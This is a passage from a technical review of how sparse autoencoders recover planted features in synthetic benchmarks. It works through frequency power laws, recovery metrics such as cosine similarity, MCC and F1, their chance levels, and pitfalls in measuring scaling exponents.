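The first two rules make children rarer than intended, and the generator compensates by sampling them more often. Suppose a parent fires on 20% of samples and its two children should fire on 5% and 3%. Dividing by the parent's frequency gives sampling probabilities of 25% and 15%. The generator then multiplies each by one plus the expected number of competing siblings, which raises them to 28.75% and 18.75%. If the features are otherwise independent, the children fire on about 5.2% and 3.2% of samples, close to the targets.

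Average strengths fall from 5 for the most frequent feature to 4 for the rarest, and the amount of variation differs between features. The activations have an average length of 28, like those at one layer of the small language model Pythia-160m. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of planted features, because they expect a language model to have more features than any SAE has latents. On average, 34 features are active at once, about 25 of them among the 4,096 most frequent.

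### One sample by hand

The whole procedure fits on paper with four features in three dimensions. Let "pet" be the parent of "dog" and "cat", with the frequencies from the example above, and let "tennis" be an unrelated feature that fires on 10% of samples. Their directions are

- pet: (1, 0, 0)
- dog: (0, 1, 0)
- cat: (0, 0, 1)
- tennis: (0.6, 0, 0.8)

Tennis has a cosine of 0.6 with pet and 0.8 with cat, because only three directions can be mutually perpendicular here.

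The thresholds are 0.84 for pet, 0.56 for dog, 0.89 for cat and 1.28 for tennis. Suppose the scores come out as 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.5, so that all four features pass. Pet is active, so gating leaves both children on. They exclude each other, and the random choice keeps dog. Say the program draws strengths of 5 for pet, 4 for dog and 5 for tennis. Pet's average strength is 4, so dog's becomes 4 × 5/4 = 5. With no offset, the activation is

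x = 5(1, 0, 0) + 5(0, 1, 0) + 5(0.6, 0, 0.8) = (8, 5, 4)

The SAE receives only these three numbers. The experimenter also records that pet, dog and tennis fired with strength 5 and that cat did not.

Projecting x onto the cat direction gives 4, although no cat is present. This interference comes with superposition. A combination of 8 of pet, 5 of dog and 4 of cat also reproduces the activation exactly with three active features, so reconstruction error and the number of active features cannot distinguish it from the true answer on this sample. The classic sparsity penalty can, because the strengths in the false answer add up to 17 instead of 15, but TopK SAEs do not use that penalty. They can learn the difference only from many samples, in which tennis keeps appearing as the same mixture.

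### Which frequencies does the benchmark really have?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write their frequency law as p_i ∝ i^(−α) and set α to 0.5. Their α is the frequency-rank exponent s, whereas the scaling theories use α for the tail exponent, s − 1. The tail exponent in the standard benchmark is therefore −0.5, so the theories' simple prediction that loss falls as N^(−α) does not apply to it.

The generated data do not fully match even the s = 0.5 in the settings. Only one child of a parent can fire at a time, so the children's frequencies cannot add up to more than the parent's. The generator assigns features to the trees in order of frequency, and most parents have children whose rank numbers are four to five times their own. At s = 0.5, such a child should be roughly half as frequent as its parent, so four of them would have to fire nearly twice as often in total as the parent does, which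 no compensation can achieve. Decode Research's *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data*, the documentation for the software, warns that full compensation may be impossible when children exclude each other.

The settings also specify a highest frequency of 0.4 and a lowest of 0.0005. These differ by a factor of 800, but i^(−0.5) falls by a factor of only 128 over 16,384 ranks, so either no feature is assigned the lowest frequency or the curve is not an exact power law. The intended frequencies would add up to about 102 active features per sample in the first case, and to 59 if the software stretches the curve linearly to meet both limits. The measured average is 34. Anyone testing a scaling exponent on this model should therefore estimate s from counts of how often each feature actually fires.

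The generator can use other values of s and more features. On one H100 GPU, it generates 100 million samples in about five minutes with 16,384 features and in about four hours with a million. So it is feasible to plant far more features than an SAE has latents.

### Measuring recovery

The simplest measures of feature recovery compare directions. If w_j is the direction of latent j, scaled to length 1, the maximum cosine similarity of planted feature i is

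R_i = max over j of cos(a_i, w_j)

Sharkey and colleagues average R_i over all planted features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* instead counts a feature as recovered if R_i is above 0.8. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) calls the share of features that pass such a threshold the feature recovery rate. An SAE with fewer latents than planted features limits this share. For example, with 4,096 latents and 16,384 features, it cannot exceed 25% unless one latent matches several features. For scaling theories, the number of recovered features is more useful than the share because it estimates the discovery count D(N).

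One latent can be the best match for several features, and the maximum cosine similarity allows this. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) does not. It pairs latents and features one to one, using the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total similarity, and then takes the average:

MCC = (1 / min(N, M)) × Σ |cos(a_i, w_j)|, summed over the matched pairs

When N ≤ M, an MCC of 1 means that every latent has learned a different feature, but the score doesn't depend on which ones. An SAE that learned only the 4,096 rarest features would score as high as one that learned the 4,096 most frequent. Testing whether SAEs learn features in order of frequency therefore requires looking at the matched pairs.

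Uniqueness checks for duplicates. Each latent j picks the planted feature i*(j) whose direction is most similar to its own, and

Uniqueness = (number of different features picked) / N

None of these measures considers when a latent fires. For that, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat each latent as a detector for the feature i*(j). Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present. Recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

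F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The SAE's score is the average over its latents. Latents are paired with features by direction, so a latent that detects one feature perfectly can still get a low F1 if its direction is closer to another feature's. This can happen with nested features, whose directions are not unique.

### How the measures can disagree

In this example, three perpendicular features fire independently, each on 10% of samples. An SAE with three latents uses two identical latents for the first feature. Its third latent covers the other two features, pointing halfway between them and firing whenever either is present. The scores are as follows.

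| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Mean of the maximum cosine similarities | 0.80 |
| Share of features above a threshold of 0.8 | 0.33 |
| MCC | 0.57 |
| Uniqueness | 0.67 |
| Mean F1 | 0.90 |

The shared latent has a cosine of 0.71 with each of its two features, so the mean of the maxima counts it twice. MCC counts it only once and has to pair the duplicate latent with a feature perpendicular to it. F1 is an average over latents, so the duplicate gets full credit and the shared latent gets 0.69. Someone who reported F1 alone could therefore call this SAE nearly perfect. Only the threshold measure shows that the SAE has cleanly found one feature out of three.

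An SAE's decoder directions can also match the true features even when its latents fire for the wrong ones. As a control, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* shuffles the decoder directions of a trained SAE among its latents. The set of directions stays the same, so MCC cannot change, but F1 should collapse because the latents now fire for the wrong features.

Even without deliberate shuffling, a latent can match its feature's direction but fail to fire on it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) compares a good TopK SAE with a deliberately degraded one, using 22 features. In the degraded SAE, 17 of the matched latents never fired in 500 samples that presented their feature alone. One of them had a cosine of 0.92 with its feature, above the study's threshold of 0.90. Even in the good SAE, 2 of the 22 matched latents also never fired in this test, though both had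 cosines above 0.9999. An SAE's encoder and decoder have separate weights, so a correct decoder direction does not guarantee that the encoder responds to the feature. A claim of recovery is much stronger if it rests on both a directional measure and F1.

### What chance alone would score

A latent that points in a random direction still has a best match among the planted features, and the more candidates there are, the better that match will be. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is roughly normal, with standard deviation 1/√d. The largest of N standard normal draws is about √(2 ln N), so the best of N random directions has a cosine with a given feature of about

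√(2 ln N / d)

Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) prove a closely related result in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*. Among n random directions, the closest pair has a squared cosine of about 4 ln n / d when d is large enough relative to ln n. The formula above gives the same leading term if N is replaced by the number of pairs, which is about n²/2.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give a different approximation, √(ln N / d), for each feature's largest overlap with another, averaged over all features. For 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, this gives 0.11, but they report about 0.15 for their model. The approximation is evidently missing a factor of √2, since √(2 ln N / d) gives 0.16 and the exact distribution, which they also derive, gives 0.15. The reported overlap is correct, so the error matters only to someone who uses the approximation to set a chance level.

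In 768 dimensions, the highest cosine expected by chance is far below the usual thresholds of 0.8 or 0.9, but it rises quickly as the dimension falls. For the 3,200 latents and 100 dimensions of *Sanity Checks*, the formula gives 0.40 and the exact distribution about 0.35, so a threshold of 0.8 is still safe. In 10 dimensions with 512 random latents, however, the exact distribution implies that 55% of planted features would have a cosine above 0.8 with at least one latent before any training. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would cut this to about 4%. A small toy model therefore needs a stricter threshold than a large one, and its recovery rate is hard to interpret without the chance level.

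The other measures also have chance levels. An untrained SAE on SynthSAEBench should have an MCC of about 0.15. Chance uniqueness is much higher, at about 0.88, because 4,096 latents that each pick one of 16,384 features at random will seldom pick the same one. A uniqueness score of 0.9 is therefore almost no evidence that an SAE has learned anything.

The F1 a latent can get by chance depends on how often its feature fires. A latent that fires at random, as often as its feature does, has an expected F1 equal to the feature's firing probability, or 0.01 for a feature present in 1% of samples. A latent that is always on gets 0.57 for a feature that fires 40% of the time, the highest firing rate in SynthSAEBench. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* accounts for this empirically by including SAEs with random weights among its controls. It also includes a perfect oracle, which has the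 true directions and firings of the 4,096 most frequent features and scores 1 on both MCC and F1.

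## Do trained SAEs show the predicted loss exponent?

No published study appears to have directly tested whether trained SAEs show the predicted loss exponent, although a small experiment in an appendix could easily have been missed. A direct test would plant discrete features whose frequencies follow a power law with exponent s above 1, train SAEs at many widths, and compare the slope of the loss with α. The existing evidence comes from SAE experiments that omit one of these steps and from experiments that test the same mechanism in other kinds of model.

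### The closest experiments with SAEs

Michaud and colleagues, who made the prediction, trained SAEs on only one manifold at a time. They studied a mixture of a manifold and many discrete features only by numerical calculation. Zaher and colleagues trained SAEs at five widths, from 256 to 4,096 latents, and fitted a slope to the losses. But each of their synthetic datasets is a single manifold, so it has no feature frequencies and no tail exponent to compare with the slope. The Gaussian noise that Gao and colleagues used also lacks feature frequencies and a tail exponent.

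The large synthetic benchmarks each tested only one SAE width, so their results can't be used to estimate the loss exponent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso planted 16,384 discrete features but gave every SAE 4,096 latents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* kept the width at 3,200.

*Beyond SAEs* (2026), which compares several kinds of SAE with a sparse coding method, comes closer on feature frequencies. The feature of rank r fires with probability min(1, C r^(−s)), for four values of s, and each SAE trains for five passes over a million samples. The study was designed to test how well the methods handle rare features, not to measure how loss falls with width.

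That formula also limits the average number of active features per sample when s is above 1, because the most frequent features account for most of the firing and no probability can exceed 1. For an exact power law, the limit is 2.6 at s = 1.5 and 5.6 at s = 1.2, however many features the experimenter plants. *Beyond SAEs* chooses C to give an average of 60 active features, then caps probabilities at 1. At s = 1.5, this would make the eight most frequent features active in every sample and reduce the average to about 24.

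A gentler solution is to flatten only the start of the curve. For example, the probabilities

p_i = 0.4 (1 + i/43)^(−1.5)

give about 34 active features per sample, as in SynthSAEBench, but fall almost exactly as i^(−1.5) once i is in the thousands.

### Multitask sparse parity

The best evidence that learning discrete items can produce the predicted exponent comes from a toy task with 500 subtasks, which Michaud and colleagues used to test the quantization model. Each input has 100 task bits and 500 control bits, and exactly one control bit is on. That bit determines which three task bits matter, and the network has to compute whether their sum is odd or even. Learning one subtask doesn't help the network with another.

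They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons for 200,000 steps. With α = 0.4, the loss fell roughly as the number of parameters to the power −0.4. With other values of α, every curve still looked like a power law, but the measured exponent was below α when α was small and above it when α was large. They suggest that a network's size may affect how well it trains as well as how much it can hold. The limited number of subtasks can't explain the low exponents, because running out of subtasks makes the curve steeper, and this effect is strongest when α is small.

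The exponent for training time was further from the prediction. If the time needed to learn a subtask is inversely proportional to its frequency p, the loss should fall with time to the power −α/(1+α), which is −0.29 here. The measured exponent was −0.45. Rare subtasks took less extra time than expected, with learning time proportional to p^(−0.81) instead of p^(−1). By itself, that would change the predicted exponent only to about −0.35. The limited number of subtasks probably explains at least part of the remaining gap.

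They also varied the size of the training set. For small α, the loss fell considerably faster than predicted, but the number of subtasks learned grew about as predicted. The difference seems to come from early stopping, because they recorded the loss at its lowest point, before the networks had learned all the subtasks they eventually would. So the measured loss exponent can differ from the prediction even when the theory is right about how many items a network learns. An SAE experiment should measure both the loss and the number of features learned.

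### A version that can be solved exactly

*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca et al., 2024) replaces the network with a model simple enough to solve by hand. The model has a ready-made function for each of the N most frequent subtasks, and training only adjusts how strongly each one is used. Because each strength is the product of two trained numbers, it stays near zero for a while and then rises quickly, following an S-shaped curve at a speed proportional to the subtask's frequency.

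After long enough training, the model has mastered all N subtasks, and the remaining loss is

(S²/2) Σ_{i=N+1}^{M} p_i

Here S is the size of the correct output and M is the number of subtasks. Apart from the constant, this is the same sum as in the discrete theory of SAEs. It falls as N^(−α) when M is much larger than N, but only if the training time grows faster than N^(1+α). With less training, training time becomes the bottleneck and adding capacity helps little.

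Simulations of the model follow these laws closely. This confirms the mathematics, but it can't show that training favours frequent items, because the model is built to contain the N most frequent subtasks. Nam and colleagues also trained ordinary two-layer networks on five subtasks with α = 0.6. After they fitted one constant to the first subtask, their model predicted fairly well when the other four would appear as training time, data or width increased. This is good evidence about the order and timing of learning, but five subtasks are too few to measure an exponent.

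Sparse parity also differs from SAE training in that each input involves only one subtask, which the control bit identifies. An SAE receives a sum of many features, usually with overlapping directions, and no signal indicating which ones are present. The parity results make the discrete theory more plausible, but they don't test whether an SAE can separate the features well enough for the theory to apply.

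### Brill's regressions

Brill's scaling experiments on clusters generated by percolation agree well with the theory but provide little evidence about the discrete prediction. In the test of model size, Brill imposed the division of capacity, and the counterpart of β (0.5) was below α (1). The loss should therefore fall mainly because the model approximates large clusters more finely rather than because it learns new ones.

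The test of dataset size leaves more to chance, since each cluster receives training points in proportion to its size. However, α/(1+α) and β are then both 0.5, which is the borderline case. For n training points, the predicted loss is proportional to

(1 + 0.5 ln n) n^(−0.5)

At 10,000 points, the predicted curve has a slope of about 0.41 instead of 0.5. The median results followed this curve well. Brill fitted only a scale factor for each cluster, using that cluster's own loss curve, and these factors ranged from 1 to roughly 20. So a sum over power-law clusters can produce the predicted curve, including its slow logarithmic correction, but neither test isolates a regime where the exponent is α.

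### Which synthetic data have an exponent to measure?

Before testing a power law, one should check that a perfect SAE would produce one. As in the discrete theory, if an SAE perfectly captures the N most frequent of M perpendicular, equally strong features, the squared error that remains is proportional to the total frequency of the others:

R(N) = Σ_{i=N+1}^{M} p_i

Replacing the sum with an integral gives the formulas in the table. The last three columns give the magnitude of the slope of R(N) on log-log axes when the number of SAE latents is 1/100, 1/10 and 1/4 of the number of planted features.

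| Frequencies | R(N), up to a constant | Slope at N = M/100 | Slope at N = M/10 | Slope at N = M/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s above 1 (slopes for s = 1.5) | N^(−α) − M^(−α) | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| s = 1 | ln(M/N) | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| s below 1 (slopes for s = 0.5) | M^(1−s) − N^(1−s) | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Log-uniform (slopes for a 20,000-fold range) | e^(−cN) − e^(−cM) | 0.10 | 0.99 | 2.5 |
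| All equal | 1 − N/M | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

In the log-uniform case, c is the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities, divided by M, and the loss falls almost exponentially with width. When the probabilities are equal, the loss falls linearly with width.

The slope settles at a positive value as M grows only when s is above 1. Otherwise it tends to zero, and any reported exponent depends on the ratio of latents to planted features. Experimenters can miss this if they test a narrow range of widths, because a short piece of almost any smooth curve looks straight on logarithmic axes.

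If SynthSAEBench's frequencies followed s = 0.5 exactly, an ideal SAE of the recommended width, M/4, would have a slope of 0.50 (see the s = 0.5 row). Mistaking this slope for the tail exponent would give α = 0.5 and s = 1.5, when the true values are α = −0.5 and s = 0.5.

Most of the popular toy models therefore cannot be used to test the power-law prediction in their standard settings. SynthSAEBench has s below 1, and the earlier generators have no power law. In the log-uniform data of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, an ideal SAE with 1,000 of the 3,200 features would remove about 95% of the error. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) generates data in which every feature fires with the same probability.

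The design in *Beyond SAEs* could test the prediction at any exponent above 1, if the SAEs were much narrower than the planted dictionary and varied in width. The other toy setups can test the more general claim that SAEs learn features in order of frequency, since R(N) gives a definite prediction for each of them, although it isn't a power law.

R(N) is a benchmark, not a strict lower limit on the loss, because latents for some features can partly reconstruct others if the feature directions overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also point out that when an SAE has fewer latents than features, the squared-error loss can favor mixing several features in one latent. An SAE could therefore get a loss below R(N) by learning the wrong features.

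### Three ways to misread the slope

Even with suitable data, plotting loss against width and fitting a straight line can give a very wrong exponent. In each of the following examples, the true α is 0.5 and the line is fitted to five widths that double from 256 to 4,096.

**A finite dictionary makes the slope too steep.** With M = 16,384 planted features, the fitted exponent is 0.70, and the slope at the widest SAE is 1.0. Planting more features helps, but very slowly when α is small. To keep the slope within 10% of α, M must be at least 11^(1/α) times N, the number of latents. That factor is 121 for α = 0.5 and about 161,000 for α = 0.2, which is close to the exponent measured on GPT-4. At α = 0.2, an SAE with 4,096 latents would need about 660 million planted features. For exponents this small, comparing the losses with the full formula is much more practical than looking for a slope of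 α.

**A loss floor makes the fitted slope too shallow.** If the loss is n^(−0.5) + 0.02, a fit that ignores the floor gives an exponent of 0.30 instead of 0.5. The floor makes up a quarter of the loss at 256 latents and more than half at 4,096. Zaher and colleagues found an effect of this size in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. At three layers, fits that included a floor gave exponents between 0.38 and 0.40. Without a floor, the exponents for the same layers ranged from 0.23 down to 0.12, which makes the layers appear to scale very differently.

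These two errors can cancel. The formula N^(−α) − M^(−α) is a power law with a negative floor. With M = 16,384 and α = 0.5, the negative term is −0.0078, so a real floor of 0.0078 would cancel it and produce a straight line with a slope of 0.5. An experimenter could then report exact agreement with the theory without noticing that the SAEs left an unexplained error. Fitting a floor along with the exponent avoids both problems only if the fit allows the floor to be negative. In the usual formula for language models, which Zaher and colleagues take from Gao and colleagues, the floor is an exponential, which forces it to be positive.

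**The sparsity penalty adds to the loss even for features the SAE has already captured.** The predicted N^(−α) scaling applies only to the reducible part of the loss. If λ = 0.1, the value Michaud and colleagues used in their manifold experiments, and there are infinitely many features, fitting a line to the total loss gives an exponent of only 0.09, because the penalty on captured features dominates.

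Plotting the squared error alone removes most of this effect but not all, because the classic penalty also shrinks each latent's value. For a feature of strength 1, the best value is 1 − λ/2, which leaves a squared error of λ²/4, or 0.0025. This is far smaller than the error of 1 for a missing feature, but it applies to every common feature, and the fitted exponent is still 0.45. TopK SAEs avoid this shrinkage but have a different source of error, since a sample may contain more than k of the features the SAE has learned.

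### Unequal training

If the time needed to learn a feature is inversely proportional to its frequency, training every SAE on the same number of samples flattens the loss curve at the width where there are too few samples to learn rarer features. This would look like a loss floor, and a fit with a free floor might include it in the estimated floor.

Training wider SAEs on more tokens doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needed to converge grew with its width N as N^0.65. If an experimenter used this rule on planted features with α = 0.5, and learning time was inversely proportional to frequency, the number of features learned would grow only as N^0.43 and the loss would fall as N^(−0.22). The measured exponent would be less than half its true value, even though every SAE had learned features in the predicted order.

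The measured 0.65 is hard to reconcile with that learning-time rule, which implies a power above 1 for any positive α. SAEs may learn rare features faster than the rule suggests, as the parity networks did to some extent. Or the loss may have appeared to stop improving while the rarest features were still unlearned, since each contributes so little to the loss. Planted features could distinguish these possibilities, which the loss alone cannot do.

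Public SAEs for language models have this problem too. The Gemma Scope SAEs that Zaher and colleagues analysed were trained on 4 billion tokens at widths up to about 16,000, and on 16 billion tokens at a width of a million. By the n^0.65 rule, the widest would have needed about 60 billion tokens. To fit exponents with floors, they discarded 19 of the 212 measurements because they broke the expected pattern, and most of these were at the two largest widths. They say that their exponents describe the SAEs as trained and might differ at convergence.

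For their synthetic manifolds, they instead used fresh samples throughout and the same stopping rule at every width. Training ended when the error improved by less than 1% over four consecutive checks, or fell below 0.001, with a limit of 20,000 steps. This is much better than a fixed budget, but it would be risky for power-law features, because a wide SAE can take a long time to learn rare features that each reduce the error by far less than 1%. Checking whether the rarest expected features have stopped improving would be safer.

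### What a decisive test would look like

The experiment could start with perpendicular features, for example 4,096 features in 4,096 dimensions and SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents. This setup matches the theory's assumptions, so a clear failure would count against the claim that SAEs give one latent to each of the most frequent features. A second version could place many more features in the same space to measure how much superposition changes the result.

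Within each version, the planted directions, strengths, total number of features, type of SAE and convergence test should stay the same across widths. The experimenter would vary the width over a factor of at least 30 and repeat the series for several frequency laws, such as s = 1.2, 1.5 and 2. One match between a slope and α could be luck, but a slope that changed with s as predicted would be hard to explain otherwise. In a control series with equal frequencies, the loss should fall linearly with width, not as a power law.

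The right L0 depends on the SAE's width. With the flattened power law given earlier, about 21 of the 256 most frequent features are active on an average sample, compared with about 31 of the 4,096 most frequent. Keeping k at 31 would force the narrow SAEs to use too many latents, and keeping it at 21 would prevent the wide ones from using enough. The cleanest choice is to match k to the expected number of active features at each width. A second series with k held constant would show how much the measured exponent depends on how k is chosen, which matters because experiments on language models usually compare widths at a fixed k.

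To predict the loss, the experimenter should multiply how often each planted feature fires by its mean squared strength, then add up the results for the features left out. This calculation already accounts for the finite dictionary and the flattened start, so the theory can be compared with the results without first fitting an exponent. The experimenter should also separate the error on features the SAE has missed from the error on those it has found, since only the first should follow R(N).

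Finally, it would help to train a second set of SAEs whose latents start at the true directions of the N most frequent features. If these reached the predicted loss and stayed there while ordinary SAEs did worse, the gap would come from training rather than from the theory's account of the best solution. If they moved away from the true directions and their loss fell further, the predicted solution would not be the best one.

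The amount of computation seems manageable. SynthSAEBench's generator can handle a million features, enough to keep the slope within 10% of α = 0.5 for SAEs with up to about 8,000 latents.

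## Do SAEs find the most frequent features first?

SAEs mostly find the most frequent features first, as long as the features fire independently. In the experiments that sorted results by frequency, SAEs generally recovered common features better than rare ones. Evidence is mixed for the simplest theory's stronger prediction, that an SAE with N latents finds exactly the N most frequent features. Among SAEs with the same width and L0, some recover almost every planted feature and others recover almost none.

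### How far down the ranking SAEs get

Peng and colleagues tested the ordering most directly, in simulations that check their recovery principle. They planted 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions. Every sample contains exactly eight features, with strengths uniform between 0 and 1, and the probability of drawing a particular set S of eight features is

Pr(S) ∝ Π_{i in S} i^(−s)

The frequencies follow this power law only approximately, because no feature can be in more than 100% of samples. For s = 1.6, the most frequent feature is in about 90% of samples and the fourth in about half. Further down the ranking, the frequencies fall almost exactly as i^(−1.6).

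The TopK SAEs had 128 to 4,096 latents, and each was trained on about a billion samples. One series kept k at the true value of 8 and varied s from 0.8 to 2.4, while another kept s at 1.6 and varied k from 1 to 32. A planted feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the feature's direction. In a separate analysis, it counted as recovered if it had its own latent that detected it with an F1 of at least 0.8 on held-out samples.

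The recovered prefix is the largest r for which the SAE has recovered at least 90% of the r most frequent features. The discrete theory predicts that r equals the SAE's width. The measure is lenient, because an SAE that missed the 100 most frequent features and found the next 900 would still have a recovered prefix of 1,000.

Peng and colleagues plot the prefix as a share of width and conclude that SAEs recover far more features than the theorem guarantees. The guarantee is easy to exceed, because even if the constant C were only 1, at s = 1.6 it would cover just the seven or eight most frequent features for an SAE with 512 latents. They also conclude that k must suit the data, though its choice is somewhat flexible.

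The right k depends on the features' frequencies as well as on how many are active. At s = 1.6, about seven of the eight features in a typical sample are among the 128 most frequent, so k = 8 suits even the narrowest SAE. At s = 0.8, only about three are, so an SAE with 128 latents has to use its other five active latents on features it has no room for. The theorem's guarantee does not apply at s = 0.8, which Peng and colleagues include as a control.

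For steep frequency laws, the 400,000-sample test set has too few examples of the rarest features for the activation-based measure to be reliable. At s = 1.6, the rarest planted feature should appear in only about six samples, and at s = 2.4, roughly two-thirds of the planted features should appear less than once. A wide SAE could therefore have a short activation-based prefix even if it had learned the features. The directional measure doesn't have this problem, but the SAE might still see too few examples in training. At s = 2.4, the rarest feature appears fewer than 200 times in a billion training samples, compared with about 15,000 times at s = 1.6.

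The discrete theory also implies that a wider SAE keeps every feature a narrower one has found. To test this, Peng and colleagues counted the latents in each SAE that had a match in every wider one. With s = 1.6 and k = 8, 94% to 96% of latents, depending on the width, had matches whose values correlated with theirs at 0.8 or more, close to the predicted 100%. This measures agreement between SAEs, not recovery of planted features, but it strongly suggests that SAEs keep most of their latents as they get wider. When k was much too small, far fewer latents kept their activation patterns, though many kept their directions.

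### The same test with nested features

A second set of simulations used 1,024 families, each with one parent feature and two children. For each sample, the generator picked four families by the same weighted rule and activated the parent and one child of each, so eight features were again active.

The directions of nested features are not unique, so Peng and colleagues remove the parent's component from both the child's direction and the latent's before comparing the two. A family counts as recovered only if the SAE finds all three members.

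The agreement between SAEs fit the theory well. For s = 1.6 and k = 8, between 92% and 99% of latents kept their activation pattern in every wider SAE. Directions were less stable in narrow SAEs. Only 61.5% of latents in the narrowest SAE kept their direction, compared with 91.8% in the SAE with 2,048 latents. Comparing only directions would therefore make more than a third of the narrowest SAE's latents look temporary, although over 90% of the SAE's latents had lasting counterparts with similar activation patterns.

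### Equal explained variance, unequal recovery

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also uses synthetic data but reports a much less encouraging result. Its 3,200 features share only 100 dimensions, and about 20 are active per sample. The SAEs had the right width and L0, so in principle each feature could have its own latent.

In the first version, every feature fires on 0.625% of samples. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features, with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The BatchTopK SAE recovered 3 of the 3,200, and the JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also found almost none. Yet these three SAEs explained about 67% of the variance, which a language model researcher might take as a sign of reasonable quality.

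A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why explained variance is uninformative here. Projecting an activation onto a planted direction gives the feature's strength, which is about 1 if it is active, plus interference from the other active features with a standard deviation of about 0.47. With almost 3,200 inactive features, about 50 will look at least as strong as a typical active one by chance. An encoder that used the true directions and kept the 20 largest projections would therefore get only about 7 of the 20 right, and it would explain about two-thirds of the variance. The same procedure with 3,200 random directions would explain a little over 60%, so with this kind of encoder, knowing every planted feature raises explained variance by only about five percentage points.

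In the second version, where frequencies are log-uniform, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were at the top of the frequency ranking. The Matryoshka SAE was a partial exception: it recovered slightly more mid-frequency features but missed some of the most frequent ones.

The paper doesn't report how much variance the recovered features carry, but it follows from the frequency distribution. For independent features with similar strengths, each one contributes variance roughly in proportion to its frequency. The most frequent fraction q of the features then carries a share of about

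1 − 10^(−4.3q)

because the frequencies span 4.3 powers of ten. The top 7% of features carry about 50% of the variance, the top 9% about 59%, and the top 43% about 99%.

Explained variance can therefore be higher or lower than the variance carried by the features an SAE recovers. The three weaker SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but the features they recovered carry at most 59%, so the rest must come from latents that match no planted feature well. The TopK SAE also explained 71%, although the features it recovered carry 99%. It lost more than a quarter of the variance by activating the wrong latents or giving them the wrong values.

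The calculation also makes 43% look less bad. If the TopK SAE recovered exactly the most frequent features, the rarest one it found appears in about one sample in 1,100, and the roughly 1,800 it missed together account for little more than 1% of the variance. Learning them would barely reduce an SAE's reconstruction error. This doesn't explain the results of the other three SAEs, which missed features that appear in 2% of samples.

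*Sanity Checks* repeats the comparison on SynthSAEBench, where features are correlated and nested, and TopK again recovered features best. A TopK SAE with k = 20 explained 90% of the variance and a BatchTopK SAE with k = 100 explained 89%, but their mean maximum cosine similarities were 0.64 and 0.49, respectively.

### What a steeper frequency curve does

The sweep in *Beyond SAEs* varies the number of planted features and the exponent s of their frequency law together. The number of features ranges from 3,072 to 12,288 in 768 dimensions, with about 60 active per sample, and s ranges from 0 to 1. Every SAE has as many latents as there are planted features.

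The paper also tests its own method, ConSDL, which replaces the encoder with a search for the sparse combination of latents that best reconstructs each sample. ConSDL adjusts the latents' directions only after this search. The table gives the average cosine similarity between planted features and latents after one-to-one matching. Random directions would score about 0.15.

| Planted features | Method | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.7 | s = 1 |
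|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | ReLU | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| | TopK | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| | ConSDL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 6,144 | ReLU | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| | TopK | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| | ConSDL | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 9,216 | ReLU | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| | TopK | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| | ConSDL | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
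| 12,288 | ReLU | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| | TopK | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| | ConSDL | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

A steeper frequency curve worsens recovery for the two smaller dictionaries, as one would expect if SAEs tend to miss rare features, but it improves the TopK SAE's recovery for the two larger ones. With 9,216 features, the TopK SAE does little better than chance when all are equally frequent, but its average rises to 0.51 at s = 0.7.

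A steeper curve must help partly by making some features common enough to learn. But only about 1,800 of the 9,216 features are more frequent at s = 0.7 than at s = 0. Even if the SAE recovered all of these perfectly and did no better on the rest than at s = 0, the average would reach only 0.38. So the SAE must also have improved on features that are rarer at s = 0.7. Perhaps an SAE that has learned the common features can account for them in each sample, which leaves less interference when it learns the others. The averages can't confirm this, because they don't separate common features from rare ones.

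In *Sanity Checks*, the BatchTopK SAE found 3 features when all were equally frequent and over 200 when frequencies varied. In both studies, unequal frequencies helped SAEs that failed with equal frequencies and hurt those that succeeded.

The sweep also confirms that ranking SAEs by explained variance can give the wrong order. On 12,288 equally frequent features, the TopK SAE explained 40% of the variance, but its directions were barely better than random. The ReLU SAE explained only 27%, although its directions were twice as close to the planted ones.

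At exponent s = 1, the cap on firing probabilities makes the six most frequent features active in every sample, so an SAE can learn about them only from changes in their strength. This may explain some of the decline at the right of the table.

### When many features are equally common

*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) studies a TopK SAE with only 80 latents for 800 planted features, which are divided into ten clusters of 80. Each sample draws one cluster, with probability proportional to 1/rank, and activates eight of its features at random.

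Every feature in the first cluster fires on about 3.4% of samples, twice as often as any feature outside it. The discrete theory therefore predicts that all 80 latents will go to the first cluster, which has exactly 80 features.

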